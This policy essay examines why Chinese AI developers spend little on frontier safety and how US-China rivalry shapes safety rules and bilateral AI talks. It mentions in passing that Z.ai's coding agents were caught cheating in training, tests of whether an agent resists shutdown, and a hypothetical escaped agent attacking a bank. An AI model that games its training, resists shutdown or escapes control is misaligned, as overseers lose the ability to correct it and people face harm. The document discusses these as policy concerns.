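Companies rarely disclose how many staff or chips they assign to frontier risks, so the evidence about their budgets is mostly indirect. One of the fullest accounts comes from Julia Chen, who has spent most of her career in China's AI sector, according to Roots of Progress' *Julia Chen*. In May 2026 she argued in her publication, Inferential Gap, that a company that is behind, short of chips and unconvinced that its models are dangerous will naturally devote its chips to capability.

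Some safeguards need a lot of computing power. Chen's example is a system that OpenAI uses to apply its safety policies while a model is running, which has taken up to 16% of the computing power for some launches. Moonshot had no spare capacity after K3's launch, so setting aside the same share for safety would have left it able to serve about a sixth fewer customers.

Several people made a similar argument to Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society at the World AI Conference in July. They told him that laboratories short of chips were more likely to cut corners, and that the United States would make more computing power available if it really cared about safety (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, 2026). Chinese developers have an interest in making this argument because they would benefit from looser export controls, but the shortage is real. According to Yicai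 Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, Liang estimated that the largest models had about 800 billion active parameters and said DeepSeek could not afford to train one that size even if it spent all its new funding on computing.

A lack of chips explains only some of the missing safety work. Monitoring millions of conversations takes a lot of computing, but asking a finished model a few thousand questions about biology takes very little compared with training it, and small nonprofits have tested Chinese models from outside the companies. A company also needs no chips to write down the test result at which it would stop developing or releasing a model.

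Developers also have little time for testing. Z.ai released GLM-5.1 in early April, GLM-5.2 in mid-June and GLM-5.3 in mid-August. Its two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3's weights was about a fifth to a quarter of the usual interval between its models. If it had tested GLM-5.3 for several months, it would probably have had a better model ready before the testing finished.

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) explains that when a company cuts its testing to move faster, it improves its own expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's, which gives the others a reason to cut testing too. Winning may end up being worth barely more than what the winner gave up for it. A compulsory delay doesn't have this effect. When Chinese companies had to wait for approval in 2023, none could legally get ahead at home by skipping the review.

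It is hard to show that haste has caused a particular company to skip tests. When DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, its documentation mentioned no pre-release safety tests. As Transformer acknowledged, DeepSeek might have run some without saying so. If it ran none, it may have thought them unnecessary.

Chen also thinks that long, exhausting hours leave staff at Chinese laboratories little time to consider arguments about extreme risks. DeepSeek is a test of this explanation. According to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*, Liang told investors that his researchers rarely work overtime and that required tasks take up no more than half their working time. Yet although the meeting lasted nearly four hours and much of it was about building AI that can do almost anything a person can, nobody mentioned the dangers of such AI.

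Having spare time evidently doesn't lead a company to discuss these risks with its investors, though its staff may discuss them elsewhere. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reported that Chen Deli, a senior DeepSeek researcher, voiced concern about AI's impact at a conference in November 2025.

### Prices, investors and silent rivals

A price war could also reduce safety budgets, since a company that earns little from each customer has less to spend on work that customers don't see. DeepSeek's cheap models set off such a war among Chinese developers in 2024, as ChinaTalk's *Deepseek* recounts. Graylin found that text chatbots still brought in little revenue in China in 2026. But by April, Chinese developers were raising prices and withdrawing unlimited-use subscriptions, according to Fortune (2026).

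DeepSeek's low prices are partly a choice. Liang said the company sets them to recover the cost of its hardware in ten months, and that it could raise them by half, or even double them, without much effect on use. If so, it could pay for much more testing. There is a limit to what it can charge, though, because anyone can host an open model. Liang said that if DeepSeek tried to make a far larger profit, other companies could offer the same model for less. Those companies would not have had to pay for the research or the safety tests.

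Investors can make a company hurry, but they also supply money that it could spend on safety. DeepSeek rejected outside investment for years, but as pressure grew from ByteDance, Moonshot and Z.ai, it raised more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion) in June 2026. TMTPOST's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026) lists computing, hiring and model development as the main uses, though some of the new staff could work on safety. Liang put in 20 billion yuan himself and kept control, so the other investors have limited power to rush him. Moonshot may soon face more pressure because it is reportedly preparing to list its shares in Hong Kong, according to Transformer.

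Companies that publish test results are at a disadvantage when others don't, because a developer that reports a weakness looks worse than one that reports nothing. DeepSeek experienced this when critics seized on its jailbreak figures. In its article on V3.2, Transformer argued that DeepSeek's silence also strengthened the case for American companies to cut corners. If dangerous models are going to exist anyway, a company can argue that releasing another makes little difference. This argument isn't evidence that any company cut corners because of V3.2.

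Competition can also push companies to do more on safety. In August, Chen predicted that Z.ai's openness about the risks of GLM-5.3 would put pressure on other Chinese laboratories. By the end of October, Moonshot had removed hacking material from the training of K3.1 Pro, and ByteDance had announced its new safety department. The timing fits her prediction, but both companies may have had other reasons, including the growing hacking ability of their own models.

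### Explanations other than competition

Many people at Chinese companies may doubt that the risks are real. Chen has met researchers who found catastrophe far-fetched, or who thought that current models were too weak to cause one and that the government would step in if that changed. Some cited the extreme controls of the zero-Covid years as proof that China could handle a crisis. Chen warns that she spoke to only a few people and that most of their answers seemed instinctive. Surveys show more optimism in China, where 83% of people agree that AI has more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 42% in the United States. But the question covers AI in general, and people can expect large benefits from AI and still worry about weapons, as several of China's leading AI scientists do.

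The lack of a legal requirement is a stronger explanation. Chinese developers carry out the required content-security tests despite scarce chips and pressure from rivals and investors. Graylin found that the laboratories generally treat safety as compliance and already consider the existing rules a burden. This suggests that they would also test for dangerous capabilities if they had to, though perhaps only as much as the law required.

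China also has few independent organisations that could press companies to do more. Chen argues that in the United States and Britain, philanthropic money and an established community of researchers have supplied companies with safety specialists and made a bad safety record damaging, because it attracts public criticism and puts off recruits. Paul Triolo, who wrote another part of the Asia Society report, is more optimistic about China. He describes a growing network of laboratories, universities and standards bodies that can evaluate advanced models. But he found little public evidence that Shanghai AI Laboratory, perhaps the strongest of them technically, could demand access to a company's model before release.

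Some developers also see safety standards as someone else's job. Laboratory staff have often told Chen that whoever deploys an open model is responsible for its misuse, and others expect the state to set any limits. This attitude saves money, so competition may encourage it, but it also reflects how the government has regulated the industry.

Chen points to China's good safety record in aviation and nuclear power, where companies face strict rules and share the damage to their industry's reputation when something goes wrong. A general weakness in Chinese safety culture is therefore a poor explanation for any lack of resources for AI safety.

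These explanations are compatible. Competition increases what a company loses by testing voluntarily, and the law determines whether testing is voluntary. If a single company controlled the whole Chinese market, it would still not have to test whether its models could help with weapons, and other people would still bear most of the harm from an attack. If the government required such tests and competition stayed the same, companies would probably run them, as they do for content. The lack of a requirement is therefore probably the more important cause, though competition increases its effect.

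### When the incentives change

Z.ai offers a rough test of whether a company does more safety work when it has more money and stronger models. It missed the deadline for its Seoul commitments when it had less money and weaker models. It listed its shares in January 2026, and by July it was raising over seven times what the listing had brought in. Its interpretability plan and the staged release of GLM-5.3 followed that summer.

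In the racing model, a smaller gap between competitors makes the leader less safe. Z.ai, a follower, did more safety work as the gap narrowed. Chen attributes this to Z.ai having more money and to dangerous capabilities becoming harder to dismiss after Anthropic's Mythos and after Z.ai's own coding agents were caught cheating in training. These changes came at about the same time, so nobody can say which mattered most. Money alone doesn't seem to be enough, because DeepSeek raised more than Z.ai and has said less about its own safety work, although it paid for an outside assessment in November.

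Foreign rules can change Chinese companies' incentives without any new Chinese law. In May, Chen thought the EU's requirements for models with "systemic risk" were the regulations most likely to improve Chinese practice soon, and she expected several companies to rush to comply before enforcement began in August. Such a rule makes every company that wants European customers pay for testing, so testing no longer puts a company at a disadvantage in that market. Graylin found that Chinese laboratories were earning a growing share of their revenue abroad, which could give foreign regulators more influence over time. State laws in California and New York have less effect, since no known Chinese model has reached their computing threshold.

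One early sign that the EU rules may be working is that the outside assessment DeepSeek commissioned is called a "systemic risk assessment", the EU's term. But the name doesn't prove that DeepSeek commissioned it because of the rules, and a company can also give up the European market instead of complying. Chen was unsure which Chinese models the rules covered and which companies valued the European market enough to comply.

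Bad publicity abroad is a less reliable incentive. An independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5 got little attention in the Chinese press and no response from Moonshot. Chen thinks similar findings might have more effect on a company with many foreign users, such as ByteDance. She also recommends making safety work cheaper, for example with ready-made tools and help with adversarial testing.

American companies under similar pressure also differ widely on safety. OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's closest rivals, yet they account for most of the American lead in safeguards, as Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China* also argues. Meta and xAI compete in the same market and have far more computing power than a Chinese start-up, but they lag well behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Differences in staff, customers and founders' beliefs probably explain some of the gap.

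Even so, competition affects the leaders too. Some American companies' pledges to pause now depend on what their competitors do, which is more direct evidence of competitive pressure on safety than anything Chinese companies have published.

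## How rivalry between the United States and China affects safety rules

People in both countries argue that safety rules would give the other country the lead in AI. The testing and disclosure rules that American lawmakers have proposed would probably delay American companies by much less than their lead over China, but a pause by the United States alone could erase that lead. The two governments resumed talks on AI in 2026 and agreed to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither has accepted limits on what its companies may build.

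### What the rules would cost

The argument against slowing American developers with safety rules is strongest when it treats their lead as a safety measure. A government can regulate only the companies within its reach. If American developers had to test and wait while Chinese ones didn't, the same dangerous abilities would still be developed, perhaps by companies that have weaker safeguards and release their models' weights openly. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made part of this argument in November 2026, when he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A Chinese official could reply that China has even less room for delay because it is already behind and short of chips. If AI soon speeds up AI research, a lead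 of a few months could become too large to close.

Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a 2025 post on a blog sympathetic to the AI safety movement, estimates how much safety rules would add to American companies' cost of training a model. It estimates the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models, at $5 million and $15 million. It assumes similar work would cost a large company $25 million, and guesses that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told the blog that staff, complexity and delay would bring the total to about 1%. The post adds another 1% for likely future demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location.

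The post also assumes that the United States has ten times China's computing power, which it equates to a lead of one to two years. If budgets stay fixed, a 2% rise in costs cuts the tenfold advantage to about 9.8. The time lost is roughly

t = T × log₁₀(1 + c)

where c is the extra cost as a share of the training run and T is the time that a tenfold advantage is worth.

| Extra cost | Time lost | Share of a 93-day lead | Share of a one-year lead |
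|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3–6 days | 3–7% | 1–2% |
| 10% | 15–30 days | 16–32% | 4–8% |
| 25% | 35–71 days | 38–76% | 10–19% |

Raschka's shortest recent estimate was 93 days, for Kimi K3.1 Pro. The 10% row allows for the post being wrong by a factor of ten. The 25% row applies if a training run costs only $1 billion but testing, staff and delay together still cost $250 million. So the conclusion depends heavily on the cost of training. The table may overstate the time lost, though. Chinese developers are only months behind despite having far fewer chips, which suggests computing power matters less than the post assumes.

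Testing before release would shrink a developer's lead less than a pause in development would. If a rule held back each release for two weeks, it would use up 15% of a 93-day lead in public models. The developer could keep training its next model in the meantime, so its lead in research would shrink much less. A pause in development would shorten both leads by a day for each day it lasted, and six months of it by American companies alone would erase their public lead by most estimates. The argument that rules lose the race is therefore a sound objection to a long one-sided pause, but few people propose one. The campaign group Pause AI, which the post describes as the most extreme, asks for a treaty that China would also sign.

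Decisions about chips matter far more. The post cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that selling China one of Nvidia's best-value advanced chips would cut the American computing advantage from 10–30 times to about twice. By the same formula, a fall from ten times to twice would shorten the American lead by 8 to 17 months. Some safety rules could protect the lead. California's law requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, which may make theft harder. The post presents a greater concern about rules such as Colorado's on discrimination by AI, which burden every school or small business that uses the technology. China competes hardest in putting AI to use, and training budgets don't reflect the effect of discouraging users.

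The same $25 million is more than four times the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run, but only about a third of 1% of the money DeepSeek raised in June 2026. The leading Chinese companies could pay for tests like these, but a small start-up might not be able to.

President Trump used the race argument after meeting Xi Jinping in Washington in September 2026. He said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and claimed a lead of at least a year, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. That figure weakens his case, because a country a year ahead could absorb even the most expensive item in the table. Published comparisons put the lead at three to seven months, which leaves less room but still enough for tests that cost 2%.

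### China's shelved AI law

China's cabinet, the State Council, listed a draft AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024. Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) interpreted the 2024 plan to mean that the legislature would receive the draft that year. Zhang Linghan, a law professor whose commentary Geopolitechs summarised, described the draft only as an item in preparation. The government never published the text.

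The next plan, released on 14 May 2025, no longer listed the draft and referred more vaguely to advancing legislation for AI's "sound development". DeepSeek's R1 had attracted worldwide attention less than four months earlier, and the government may have dropped the law to avoid holding back a successful company.

The timing doesn't establish that, because concern about burdening companies predates R1. In April 2024, Chinese universities and legal institutes published a model law that required licences only for AI on a special list and simple registration for the rest, partly to protect the industry's expectations. The shelving was also only partial, since the legislature kept AI legislation in its own plans for 2025 and 2026, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*.

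Chinese lawmaking habits offer another explanation. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Calls For Effective Legislation* describes an approach in which China regulates particular uses first and writes a general law once it has enough experience. It argues that a general law written too early would be too vague for industries with very different risks. It also recommends that lawmakers concentrate for now on removing barriers to AI development, so they may be both cautious about a general law and eager to compete. Public evidence doesn't show how much either motive mattered in 2025.

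The State Council revived plans for the law in May 2026, when it promised to "accelerate" comprehensive AI legislation. Industry insiders quoted in *What do China's plans for 'comprehensive' new AI law mean* (Zhang, 2026) took this as a sign that China now had enough practical experience. By October, scholars were circulating drafts again, including one from Zhejiang University. The business magazine Caixin reported that the state planning agency also promised faster work on a basic law on 3 November. Competition with the United States was no weaker than in 2025, so it can't by itself explain why China backed away from the law and then returned to it.

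A comprehensive law would not necessarily address frontier risks. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) lists data, computing power, algorithms, property rights and supply chains among the subjects on the State Council's agenda. Adding a duty to test for dangerous capabilities would close the largest gap in the filing system.

### American calls to slow down, and the Chinese replies

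In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI called for companies to moderate the development of the most advanced models. Anthropic also wanted independent monitors inside AI companies. Chinese state media treated the calls as a trap. A China Daily editorial, quoted in Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance and compared the plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Global Times accused Anthropic of following a "Cold War playbook". When asked about the calls, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun criticised "fearmongering" and called for open and inclusive development.

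None of these replies showed that the risks were imaginary. Global Times even argued that excluding China would increase the danger of losing control of AI. Brian Tse of Concordia AI said that Chinese and American experts largely agreed on the risks but framed and ranked them differently.

Chinese scholars had set out conditions for cooperation in May, before the companies' calls. AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026) collects several of their views. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on testing methods and safety incidents, but said China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that the United States wrote alone. She also wanted developing countries to take part. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, focused more on the two powers, arguing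 that only they could lead the world towards an effective framework. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and preferred narrow projects, such as joint exercises on AI incidents.

Whether a slowdown would preserve American dominance depends on its design. If every company froze its models at their present level, the Chinese ones would stay months behind for as long as the freeze lasted. If all companies instead had to stop at the same level of capability, the Americans would reach it first and have to wait, and the Chinese could catch up. Chinese readers have some reason to suspect that a slowdown would take the first form. According to Fudan University, Anthropic published a report during the May summit in which it called advanced chips essential for frontier models and warned of loopholes in the export controls. A company that wants both a slowdown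 and tighter controls may sincerely believe that each reduces risk, but a competitor will notice that the combination also protects its position.

Trump's suspicion ran the other way. In September he said that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead.

### What the two governments have agreed

An earlier round of official talks, in Geneva in May 2024, went badly. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy specialists who wanted the export controls lifted. Later that year, Xi and President Biden did agree that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Formal talks on AI risks then stopped for two years.

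Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks on AI in Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the aim was to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors, a category that would include terrorists and criminal gangs. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported that at the Washington summit later that month, the leaders established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new name for AI in general, so the title doesn't limit the talks to systems smarter than people. ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that on 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share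 good practices for testing models before release. Testing would be the most useful subject for them to discuss in addressing frontier risks, because Chinese developers publish little about dangerous capabilities.

The incident channel could help if, for example, an escaped agent attacked a bank and the other government mistook the attack for a deliberate strike. But a week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. To report an incident, a government would also have to know about it and be willing to admit it.

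Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and to allow no major autonomous military action. The promise extends the 2024 idea beyond nuclear weapons, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, it did not appear in any written statement. It also does not affect what a company must test before releasing a chatbot. At the same summit, Trump said he opposed any "globalist regulation" of the technology.

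The two presidents are due to meet again at the G20 summit in the United States in December. Their trade truce expires in January (Africanews, *China pushes back against US plans for new tariffs*, 2026), and Washington was reportedly planning new tariffs. The AI dialogue began as part of the trade talks, so a new trade war could interrupt it.

### Barriers between safety researchers

The US Commerce Department added Z.ai to its Entity List in January 2025 and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence two months later. American organisations generally need a licence to send controlled technology to listed organisations. They can still discuss published research with them, but joint work with unpublished testing tools is legally riskier. Z.ai and the Academy would be natural partners for safety work, since Z.ai helped write the framework for open weights and the Academy has hosted foreign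 safety scientists. Little public evidence shows how many projects the listings have prevented.

Remler (2026), in *Red Lines*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, argues that no Chinese company can legally or politically refuse the Communist Party's requests. He cites the 2017 intelligence law, which obliges organisations to assist state intelligence work, and a national strategy for moving civilian technology into the armed forces. He concedes that practical obstacles slow the military's adoption of that technology. Because his argument is about what the state could demand, it applies to every Chinese laboratory and can't show which ones work for the military.

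This matters most for tests that are dangerous in themselves. A method for drawing out a model's full hacking ability helps a safety team measure the risk, but it could also help a military unit use that ability. Researchers can worry much less about sharing a test of whether an agent resists shutdown. Governments could therefore keep some safety work open even if they assumed that militaries would get access to it.

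Informal contact has continued through "Track Two" meetings, where experts and former officials talk privately without having to agree on a public position. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology, attended several substantive meetings of this kind on AI in Shanghai and Beijing in the summer of 2026, according to KPBS's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026). Jack Shanahan, a retired American general, says years of such talks made the 2024 nuclear statement possible. Such talks work slowly, though, and cannot give a foreign tester access to a company's unreleased model.

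Leaders who are willing to cooperate still need officials who can carry out their agreements. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to test models, set thresholds and authorise action, the summits will produce "a channel rather than a process". Turnover among senior American officials makes this harder. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, says earlier talks often turned into exchanges of grievances or collapsed over unrelated disputes.

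### Whether chip controls buy time

Supporters of chip controls think the controls help safety by keeping the most dangerous models in fewer hands for longer. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire expects Beijing not to negotiate in good faith and argues that only a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through chip controls can change its calculations.

Paul Triolo objects, according to Domino Theory, that publicly attributing Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical talks on safety harder. Some evidence supports this. A former American official recalls in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that China at first gave the Biden administration's proposal for AI talks a "cold shoulder", partly because of the export controls. Yet China later agreed to talk while the controls were still in force. In November 2026 Washington announced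 new limits on renting chips three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but Xi still called for coordination on AI risks, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chip controls evidently don't prevent talks between leaders, but they may do more harm to detailed cooperation, which requires trust between laboratories.

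Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University has suggested discussing chips in separate meetings, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Under the opposite approach, "chips for safety", the United States would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Such a deal would be hard to enforce, because the United States couldn't take back the chips if China broke its promises.

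A shortage of chips slows the growth of dangerous capabilities at Chinese companies, but it also leaves them less computing power for monitoring and gives them a reason to publish their models' weights.

The controls can give American developers more time, but they don't require anyone to use it for safety. Trump wants to keep the American lead and refuses to slow down. If American companies use the extra months only to build stronger models, the main safety benefit is that Chinese models reach each dangerous level of capability later, which gives hospitals, banks and software maintainers more time to prepare.
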